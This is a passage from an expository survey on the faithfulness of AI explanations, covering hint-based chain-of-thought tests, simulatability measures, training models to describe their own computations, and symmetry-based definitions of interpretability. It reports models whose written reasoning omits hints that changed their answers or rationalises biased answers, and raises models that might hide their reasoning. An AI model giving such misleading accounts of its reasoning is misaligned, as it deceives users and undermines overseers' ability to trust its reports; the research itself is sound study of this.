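Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Suppose the gas company's model marks an email as urgent whenever it contains two exclamation marks in a row, and otherwise as routine. The explanation "It is urgent because the customer can smell gas" is plausible but unfaithful. The manager may not believe the faithful explanation, "It is urgent because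 of the exclamation marks", but could check which one is faithful by deleting the exclamation marks and seeing whether the label changes.

The plausible explanation is the more dangerous one here, because a manager who accepted it would expect the model to catch a calmly worded report of a gas leak. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly worry that a judge who sees an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might take the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

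"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" argues that people can't assess faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need one. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. In the paper's fictional example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of explanation more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

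Herrera distinguishes both properties from truthfulness, which is agreement with facts about the world. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 described a correct way to add, but apparently not the way Haiku had done it.

Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will diverge from the model on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They would rather measure how faithful a method is on a particular task or kind of input. The gas company might accept an explanation that holds for English emails even if it fails for Polish ones.

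### Kinds of explanation

The main kinds of explanation differ in how much access to the model they require.

| Kind | Example for the gas email | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for input words | The exclamation marks score 0.9 and "gas" scores 0.1 | Inputs and outputs for some methods, internals for others |
| Similar example | Another email that the model marked as urgent | A record of past emails and their labels |
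| Counterfactual | With one exclamation mark, the model would have marked it as routine | Inputs and outputs |
| Stated rule | The model marks emails with two exclamation marks as urgent | Inputs and outputs, to test the rule |
| Self-explanation | "I marked it as urgent because of the gas leak" | A reply from the model |

Some methods score words by deleting or changing parts of the prompt and recording how much the output changes. Others take the scores from the model's attention patterns, which requires access to its internals. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers regarded attention as interpretable by design until studies cast doubt on its faithfulness. To test a set of scores, researchers can delete the highest-scoring words, which should change the answer, or the lowest-scoring ones, which should not. Such scores generally assume that each word contributes independently, so two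 words that would each be enough to produce the answer may both get low scores.

A similar example shows which emails the model treats alike, but the user has to guess why. Finding the training examples that shaped an answer is harder and generally requires the weights as well as the training data. A counterfactual includes a foil, the alternative outcome to compare with the actual one, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) notes that counterfactuals can explain a decision without anyone examining the model's internals. A rule covers many inputs, so a tester can look for emails that break it.

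A model can give a self-explanation after its answer, or it can write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. Only reasoning written beforehand can help produce the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Asking for an explanation can also influence the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so the model may explain a different decision from the one it would have made without the request.

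### Does visible reasoning mention what changed the answer?

The best-known tests of visible reasoning add something to the prompt that sways the model, then check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by solved examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent and that the models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When the pattern led the models to a wrong answer, they argued for that answer in detail.

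Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old. These rates may still have been an improvement on ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful, although the comparison used only one benchmark and one type of hint.

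In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the hint test on three small open models. They asked a question, then repeated it with an added line, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", that suggested an answer the model had not given. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, and counted the reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the suggestion. For every combination of model, dataset and type of hint, the reasoning left out the suggestion in at least 80 per cent of these cases.

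Zaman and Srivastava then argued that the test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget individual steps and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without written reasoning. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning passed at least one of these tests. They also found that a hint the reasoning doesn't mention can still influence the answer through that reasoning.

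These results show that the written reasoning often matters, but they don't fully answer the original complaint. The hint test keeps only cases in which adding the suggestion changed the answer, for example from A to B. If someone asks why the model chose B rather than A, by Miller's account the suggestion is the cause to mention, because it is the difference between the two cases. Reasoning that argues for B without mentioning the professor's suggestion may have helped produce the answer, but it leaves out what the person asking most needs to know.

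Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's suggestion, that chance reached almost 90 per cent with 16 responses from Google's Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or formatting. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of responses unless the model never mentions the hint. If each response had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>, or about 89 per cent, but a user normally reads only one response.

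Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They give four criteria for faithful reasoning, which they illustrate with the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm:

- The steps must be relevant. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step did no work.
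- The conclusion must depend on the steps. If the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model answers 32, the geometry it writes out is not why it gave that answer.
- The reasoning must be complete enough to include every critical cause.
- The reasoning must be sound. A model that calculates the third side as 16 cm, then uses the correct value of 13 cm without comment, must have reached 13 by some route it did not write down.

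The last criterion, soundness, is hard to defend as a condition of faithfulness, because a faithful report of bad reasoning would itself be unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't a strict requirement, but they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. The triangle example fails because its written steps don't lead to the model's answer, which is a different problem from unsoundness.

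Other researchers insert mistakes into a model's reasoning, on the assumption that a model that relied on its reasoning would change its answer. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* Their own method for selecting explanations scored best on average but did worse on this test. They attribute this to its higher accuracy, since a method that tends to reach the right answer is less likely to change it. The test therefore partly measures ability, and a strong model can look unfaithful because it ignores an obvious mistake.

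Faithfulness also seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites a finding that reasoning can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study in which probes of the activations, taken before the model had written any reasoning, predicted whether it would use a hint. The probes performed as well as a language model that read the full reasoning afterwards. This shows that much of the relevant information was present before the first written step, though not that the decision was already final.

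Many papers nevertheless rely on a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought. It classified 21.7 per cent of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as having central claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because hints mislead newer models less often. Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues call counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation's precision is the share of follow-up questions that the model answers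 as the reader expects, counting only questions whose answers the reader can infer from the explanation. Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is higher when an explanation supports predictions about more varied questions.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said it was not hard to find pork belly there. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate. To check their method, Chen and colleagues made the model justify answers it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

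A reader could have predicted many of these answers without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without one, using the formula

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, they add 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, a normalised gain of one third.

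Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two facts. Most pairs came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Each model judged the first case and explained its decision, and five other language models predicted its judgement on the second. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. The normalised gain averaged 43 per cent on a diabetes dataset but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

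Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve.

To test whether models' explanations of their own answers draw on self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the value seems to come from stating sensible reasons for an answer, and a small part from self-knowledge.

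Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which compared self-explanations with scores for parts of the input. GPT-5 mini predicted how three small open models would answer the second question in each of 1,204 pairs, where both questions were about the same Wikipedia passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

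| Explanation of the first answer | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words gave too little context to make a prediction, and fluent rewriting added little. The reasoning helped most, but much of the help came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

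People may gain less from a model's explanations than language models do. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 questions, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but they sometimes misled people who had been right before reading them. One volunteer read that carrying mail was less dangerous than some other jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

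Language models in the same study gained between 15 and 32 points on average, and their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues had found better agreement, with GPT-4 matching human readers about as well as the readers matched each other. Until larger human studies resolve this difference, results that use language models in place of human readers are weak evidence about how much people learn.

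### Training models to explain their own computations

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for describing its own workings correctly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues tried to train for this directly. They used interpretability methods to answer questions about a target model, then trained a copy of the model to give the same answers in words. The target stayed fixed, so the trained copy was strictly describing the model it came from rather than itself.

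They asked three types of question. The first was what kind of text activates a particular feature, and they judged answers against the feature's automatic label. The second was what activation patching would do, for example whether the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" would change, and to what, if it received activations from "Rome is the capital of". The third was whether removing a line such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer. For the last two types, they found the correct answer by making the change and recording the result.

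The table shows how often each explainer was exactly right about Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in per cent.

| Question | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Training made a large difference. Before training, Qwen said that a hint mattered on only 8.6 per cent of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that it mattered on about half. Qwen also explained its own behaviour better than Llama explained Qwen's, which Li and colleagues attribute to Qwen's "privileged access" to its own internals.

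The evidence for that interpretation is mixed. Qwen led Llama by 25 points on the hint question, but that question is about behaviour, and anyone could answer it by deleting the hint and asking again. A trained copy of Qwen may do well because it can work out how it would answer itself, without inspecting any mechanism. Qwen's lead was only 10 points on the question about activations, which is closer to mechanism.

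On the feature question, two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B described its features about as well as its own copy did. Llama 3.1 70B did worse, scoring 63.9 out of 100 to the copy's 76.2. The 70B model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a translation from the smaller model's activations to its own. Much of the copy's advantage on this task therefore seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which close relatives can also have. The standard for judging answers is also weakest on this question, because automatic labels can score well even on networks that have learned nothing.

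Still, the trained explainers did far better than the untrained ones on new examples, so models seem able to learn, at least partly, to describe themselves faithfully. It is harder to know whether this ability would extend to questions that no interpretability method can yet answer, because researchers would have nothing to check the answers against.

### Is it enough to predict behaviour?

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether reading it helps someone better predict the model's answers to similar questions. Barez and colleagues are stricter, counting an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision.

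The predictive standard matches what many users want, which is to know how the model will treat the next case. Testers can apply it to a commercial model whose internals they can't see, and they don't have to agree on what the mechanism is. Faithfulness to the mechanism also isn't enough to make an explanation useful, since a model's raw weights would meet that standard.

Two models can give the same answers by reasoning differently, so predicting a model's answers correctly doesn't establish how it produces them. For example, a program that adds by carrying the 1 can give the same sums as Haiku, which uses a different method. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that models that always give the same answers must reason in the same way. If that were true, perfect prediction would reveal the mechanism, and the dispute would disappear.

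Predictive tests can also leave the causes of a model's behaviour open. ProPublica's model of COMPAS used race to reproduce the tool's scores, but this did not show that COMPAS itself used race. A tester could catch a mistake of this kind by changing the defendant's race, keeping age and criminal history the same, and checking whether the score changes. The study by Mayne and colleagues partly follows this approach by using pairs that differ in only one or two facts. A well-chosen predictive test can therefore rule out some false accounts of causes without anyone looking inside the model.

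Testing how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour is informative only about the kinds of cases tested. If nearly every customer who reports a gas leak uses exclamation marks, "the model looks for gas leaks" and "the model looks for exclamation marks" will predict the model's labels almost equally well. The two explanations give different predictions when a customer reports a leak without exclamation marks, but such a case would barely affect an average over ordinary emails. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure concerns the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

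The manager of the gas company could settle this question by testing calm emails, because the manager has thought of it. A predictive test offers less protection against failures that nobody has thought to test for, or against a model that explains itself accurately in ordinary cases but misreports its reasons in a few. Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness in settings where a model may try to hide its reasoning. Evidence about the mechanism could help in these cases if researchers' partial maps of the model include the relevant part.

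## Can interpretability and explainability be defined as forms of invariance or equivariance?

Robustness can be defined exactly in terms of invariance and equivariance. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to define interpretability and models' descriptions of themselves in the same way. Their definitions are usable, but the three properties remain distinct because each involves a different comparison. Robustness depends on how a model's answers compare with each other. The new definition of interpretability compares a model with a person, and the new account of self-description compares what a model says about itself with how it behaves.

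### Predicting a model in one's own terms

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a wheel and a numeric display, whose owner has lost the manual. When the owner turns the wheel to 6, the display drops to 1 and the room gets too hot. At 4, the display shows 2 and the room is comfortable. The owner can get from the wheel to a conclusion about comfort in two ways. One is to let the thermostat run, read the 2 and translate it as "comfortable". The other is to translate "wheel at 4" into "medium heat" and reason that medium heat is comfortable. If both routes always lead to the same conclusion, the owner can predict the thermostat without knowing any electronics.

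In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) base their definition of interpretability on this idea. They argue that earlier definitions, including those of Lipton and Miller, give no method for testing whether a model is interpretable or for designing one that is. They hypothesise that a model is interpretable to a person if it meets four conditions, which they call symmetries.

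The thermostat illustrates the first, inference equivariance. Let f be the model and h the person's mental model of it. Let τ translate the model's inputs into the person's terms, and let τ' do the same for its outputs. The condition is that, for every input x,

h(τ(x)) = τ'(f(x)).

On the left side of the equation, someone translates the input and then applies the person's mental model. On the right side, someone runs the model and then translates its output. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call the model partly interpretable if the equation holds for only some inputs. They also point out that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable person.

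The equation is too easy to satisfy. Suppose someone translates every prompt as either "a prompt the model will refuse" or "a prompt it will answer". The equation then holds for any model, because the translation already includes the prediction that the mental model was supposed to make. The equation can also hold for a person who knows nothing about the model's mechanism. For example, anyone who can add can predict that Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer 95 to 36 + 59. Barbiero and colleagues accept that predicting a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting it.

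### The other three symmetries

Each of the remaining symmetries answers a difficulty with the first.

Nobody can check the equation for every input. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. That is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, contrary to what Barbiero and colleagues write, but checking them all at a billion per second would still take about 40 trillion years. Text has even more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible prompts of ten tokens.

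Information invariance is meant to make the check manageable. It requires a summary Z of the input that is much smaller than the input X but keeps everything relevant to the output Y. In symbols,

I(Y; X | Z) = 0,

which means that once someone knows Z, the rest of the input tells them nothing more about the output. Take the gas company's model that marks an email as urgent if it contains two exclamation marks in a row. The summary is a single yes-or-no fact, so the tester has two cases to check instead of one for every possible email.

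The saving depends on knowing that the summary Z is complete, meaning that nothing outside Z ever affects the output. A designer can guarantee this by building a model that receives only Z. For an ordinary language model, showing this would mean searching the same enormous set of inputs again.

Some translations are also wrong. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of words paired with a set of objects, where the words are exactly those true of all the objects and the objects are exactly those that fit all the words. Concept-closure invariance requires a translation to preserve this pairing. Suppose the objects are a black cat, a black shoe and a white shoe. Translating "black" as the French *noir* is sound because both words apply to the cat and the black shoe, but translating it as *chaussure* ("shoe") is unsound because that word applies to the two shoes. Similarly, a researcher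 who labels a model's feature "sports" makes an unsound translation if the feature is also active on text about something else.

Finally, a person may understand every concept a model uses and still be unable to follow what it does with them. Structural invariance therefore requires the model's calculation to belong to a family of functions that the person can reason about. Someone who can reason only about linear relationships needs a linear model. A doctor using a risk score may need one that never falls when a symptom worsens.

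Barbiero and colleagues use these conditions to rule out methods that score input words or pixels after the fact, because these don't supply a smaller summary. They also rule out decision trees that work on individual pixels, because a pixel isn't a human concept. They exclude sparse autoencoders, and concept-based models in which an unrestricted neural network turns the concepts into an answer, because the calculation has no form that a person could know in advance.

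### A model that a researcher can interpret and a student cannot

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate structural invariance with exclusive or (XOR), a rule that says yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Their model is probabilistic. For inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each either 0 or 1, the probability of "yes" is

σ(α(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 2x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>) + β),

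where σ converts a score of any size into a probability. With α = 8 and β = −4, the model behaves as follows.

| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | Score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 2% |

A student can use only scores of the form w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b, in which each input contributes separately. The student's scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + 2b, and so do its scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the model, the first pair adds up to −8 and the second to 8, so no choice of weights can match both. Haiku needs lookup features to add for the same reason. The student can match the model's likelier answer in at most three of the four cases.

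A researcher can also reason with a term that stays at zero until both inputs are on:

a<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub> max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1) + b.

Setting a<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>2</sub> = 8, a<sub>3</sub> = −16 and b = −4 reproduces all four scores. When both inputs are on, for example, the score is 8 + 8 − 16 − 4 = −4. The same model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

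Whether the model counts as interpretable also depends on which concepts the student has. Suppose the student has the concept "the inputs differ", as most people do, and let d be 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The model's score is then 8d − 4, which is a straight line, and the student can predict it perfectly. Applying the definition to a real person therefore requires knowing which concepts and kinds of calculation that person can handle, and Barbiero and colleagues assume that this information is given.

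### Why this is not robustness

The equation for interpretability looks much like the one for equivariance:

f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)) for robustness,

h(τ(x)) = τ'(f(x)) for interpretability.

In the first condition, g turns one input into another, such as a prompt into its paraphrase, and the same model f appears on both sides. In the second, τ turns an input into a person's description of it, and the person's mental model h is a different function from f. Testing the first condition requires running the model twice, while testing the second requires running it once and asking a person once. Ordinary equivariance would be the special case of the second condition in which h was the same function as f and τ turned one input into another.

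A model can satisfy either equation without the other. The exclamation-mark model satisfies all four symmetries for a manager who knows its rule. The manager can predict every label using a concept anyone can grasp and a rule with one condition. But the model isn't robust, because calmer wording makes it miss a leak.

In the opposite case, a model might correctly identify the author of an unsigned page despite typos, odd spacing and changes of font. It is robust to those changes, but a reader who can't recognise the author or follow how the model identifies them can't predict its answer. The example needs a task that the reader can't do, because a reader who could reliably recognise authors could predict a reliable model's answer by naming the author themselves.

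### Objections and replies

Barbiero and colleagues answer three objections. The first comes from Murphy, who wrote in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, partly because it depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their four symmetries refer to a particular person, so the definition can be universal even though its results depend on the person. This is a fair reply about the form of the definition, but Murphy could answer that the difficult part is describing the person, which the formula does not specify how to do.

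Another objection is that symmetries may not cover everything people mean by interpretability. Simplicity, for instance, has no agreed formal definition, so nobody can yet tell whether the four symmetries account for it. Barbiero and colleagues reply that a newly identified property might lead to a further symmetry or a refinement of an existing one. This flexibility makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because any counterexample could become a fifth symmetry.

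They also expect complaints that the mathematics will put people off. Their general definition uses category theory, which few interpretability researchers use. They reply that each symmetry has an intuitive example, and the XOR case supports this, since it needs only school algebra.

Joshi and colleagues regard symmetries as a complement to their own work on what the available evidence can establish, but they object that the definition leaves out what goes wrong in practice when a method violates a symmetry. Someone who learns that a sparse autoencoder fails structural invariance still doesn't know whether to expect mislabelled features, unreliable steering or no noticeable effect.

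Their other worry is a streetlight effect, named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Suppose a feature makes a model refuse more often but matches no human concept. A researcher who looks only for structure that fits human concepts could miss it. The definition could still reveal that something was missing, because a model that relied on such a feature would not qualify as interpretable if its output could change when no shared concept had changed. But the definition would not help identify the feature, and a researcher who responded by building models without such features would never study it.

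Researchers also disagree about what "actionable" means. Barbiero and colleagues call a definition actionable if it leads to tests and designs. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply the word to findings that enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. A model could satisfy every symmetry without anyone learning anything useful from it.

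### The Standard Interpretable Model

Later in 2026, an overlapping team turned the idea into a procedure in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026). The procedure starts with premises about what a particular user needs, turns each premise into a symmetry, and turns each symmetry into a quantity that should equal zero. A developer can measure that quantity in an existing model, penalise it during training, or choose an architecture that keeps it at zero. Different premises would give a different theory of interpretability, much as different postulates give different geometries.

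Their main example assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word applies, and limited time to think. It has three symmetries instead of four:

- The model's concepts must change in the same direction as the person's. If enlarging an apple in a picture raises the person's score for "size", it must raise the model's score too.
- The output must stay the same under any change to the input that leaves all the shared concepts unchanged. Writing c(z) for the concept scores of an input z, f(g(z)) = f(z) whenever c(g(z)) = c(z).
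- The calculation must belong to a family of functions the person can handle. For a person who reasons linearly, the output at c must equal the average of the outputs at c + δ and c − δ. A straight line passes. The function c<sup>2</sup> fails, because the average comes to c<sup>2</sup> + δ<sup>2</sup>.

The rule about shared concepts transforms the input, so it is much closer to robustness than inference equivariance is. However, a robustness test uses changes that preserve the correct answer, while this rule covers changes that preserve the shared concepts. If the only shared concept is "contains two exclamation marks", the gas company's model satisfies the rule but still misses calmly worded reports of leaks. The author-identifying model breaks the rule if it correctly changes its answer because of a stylistic habit that has no name.

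Barbiero and colleagues measure violations of this rule by comparing the directions in which a small change to the input changes the output with those in which it changes the concepts. A score of 0 means the concept directions account for every direction that changes the output, and 1 means they account for none. With one output direction and one concept direction at an angle θ, the score is 1 − cos<sup>2</sup>θ, so an angle of 45 degrees gives 0.5.

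They applied the measure to Qwen2.5, an older open model, treating its written chain of thought as the concepts. The score was consistently above 0.8, and they conclude that chain-of-thought explanations are not interpretable. The result does suggest that the reasoning text accounts for little of what changes the answer. But the rule requires the answer to depend only on that text, so a model that used its reasoning could still violate the rule if it relied equally on the question. The measure also concerns tiny numerical changes, whereas real prompts differ by whole words.

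Steerling-8B, the model with a built-in layer of named concepts, did much better. Its score fell below 0.1 once the analysis included about 500 of its roughly 33,000 labelled concepts. The analysis left out about 101,000 other concepts that the model had learned without labels, so it doesn't show that 500 labelled concepts account for the complete model's behaviour. Even 500 concepts are too many for a person to keep track of, and cutting the number of active concepts to 16 made the predictions worse.

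One test of concept meanings closely resembles a robustness test. The researchers showed pairs of images to two vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, and asked which image was redder. Swapping the images should swap the answer between "A" and "B". Often it didn't, so the models' ranking of redness depended on the order of the images. For one of the two models, Moondream2, the researchers recovered a perfect ranking by comparing its internal representations of the images with a series of examples already sorted by redness. The representations therefore contained the information needed, and the fault was probably in how the model turned it into an answer.

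The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes only from how people design models. To support it, Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A model that predicted each token from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. They then added a residual, a second component that supplies the information the concepts lack. In their preferred design, the residual can't influence how the concept-based part learns, so a user can switch it off and be left with a purely concept-based model.

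With the residual on, this model had the lowest perplexity of the interpretable designs, and intervening on its concepts affected the next token about twice as much as in a design with an unrestricted residual. According to the paper's summary, such models match ordinary ones with no compromise on interpretability, but in the detailed results residuals close most of the gap, not all of it. Interpretability is also still compromised, because with the residual on, something that no concept registers can change the next token, which violates the second symmetry. With the residual off, the model satisfies the symmetry, but its perplexity returns to roughly the level of the concept-only model. The design makes clear which part of the model a person can follow, and lets them choose between using only that part and getting better predictions.

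The paper also rates existing methods against the three symmetries. Attribution graphs, which the Anthropic team used to trace Haiku's addition, fail all three, because they describe part of what a model does without restricting what it can do. On this view, interpretability is something developers build into a model, whereas under the working definition given earlier, researchers can also make an unchanged model more interpretable by learning how it works. Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether their symmetries are exhaustive.

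### When a self-description matches behaviour

Pres and colleagues extend their consistency formula from sycophancy and contradictory facts to models' descriptions of themselves. Every input in the earlier cases is an ordinary prompt, but here one input is a question about the model, such as "When do you mark an email as urgent?", and the others are ordinary prompts together with the model's answers to them.

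They apply this to descriptions of a model's behaviour, its uncertainty, its internal mechanisms and the effects of its training. A description can explain the difference between two cases or summarise many cases. If a model claims to get about 70 per cent of maths questions right, for example, a tester can count how many it gets right. That comparison needs an answer key, although many consistency checks don't. Consistency guarantees little about a model's ability, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions and reports 50 per cent confidence describes its own accuracy correctly.

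The same check can expose a false reason. Suppose the gas company's model wrote that it had marked an email as urgent because of the leak. If it also marked emails with exclamation marks but no leak as urgent, those labels would contradict the stated reason.

Training can repair such a mismatch by changing the model's account to fit its behaviour, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or by changing its behaviour to fit the account, which they call self-alignment. The gas company would presumably want self-alignment, because a model that responds to leaks is more useful than one that accurately describes its response to punctuation. A lender whose model uses applicants' postcodes, contrary to the model's own account, may want self-description while it investigates and self-alignment afterwards. The consistency score is the same either way, so a developer can't use it to decide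 which to change.

Vague descriptions such as "I try to be helpful" pass too easily because they fit almost any set of answers. Pres and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which models become so cautious that they never contradict themselves.

### One behaviour, two mechanisms

A consistency check can miss differences in how two models compute the same outputs. For example, two toy models can both compute XOR, and so give identical outputs for all four inputs, using different parts. Model A has one part that detects whether at least one input is on and another that detects whether both are, and it outputs 1 if only the first part is active. Model B has one part that detects whether only the first input is on and another that detects whether only the second is, and it outputs 1 if either part is active.

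The description "I say yes when exactly one input is on" is accurate for both models. Now suppose both give a second description: "I check whether at least one input is on, then rule out the case where both are." This is true of A and false of B. But it implies the same four answers as the first description, so both models pass a check against ordinary behaviour. The check measures whether a description matches the model's answers, and a false account of the mechanism can still match them.

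Pres and colleagues can bring in the mechanism by allowing a run with patched activations to count as one of the cases that a description must fit. Disabling one part of each toy model then shows that the models differ.

| Inputs | Both models, intact | A without its "both" part | B without its "only the first" part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
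| 1, 1 | no | yes | no |

The second description implies that disabling some part of the model would change its output for (1, 1) from no to yes without affecting its other outputs. Model A has such a part, but Model B doesn't, because disabling either of B's parts can only change a yes to a no.

Consistency can therefore capture something about mechanisms, but only as much as the interventions reveal. Knowing which activations to change takes ordinary interpretability research. Joshi and colleagues point out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and a small set of interventions may also fail to distinguish them. Predicting an intervention's effect is also different from explaining it. Pres and colleagues describe checking whether an explanation correctly predicts the changed output, so a model could pass by naming the right output but giving the wrong reason.

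The four symmetries have a similar limitation. The researcher's formula for XOR fits A and B equally well because it describes only which outputs follow from which inputs. The definition would distinguish A from B only if it required the person's concepts to match parts that the model actually uses, as the concept layer in Steerling is designed to ensure.

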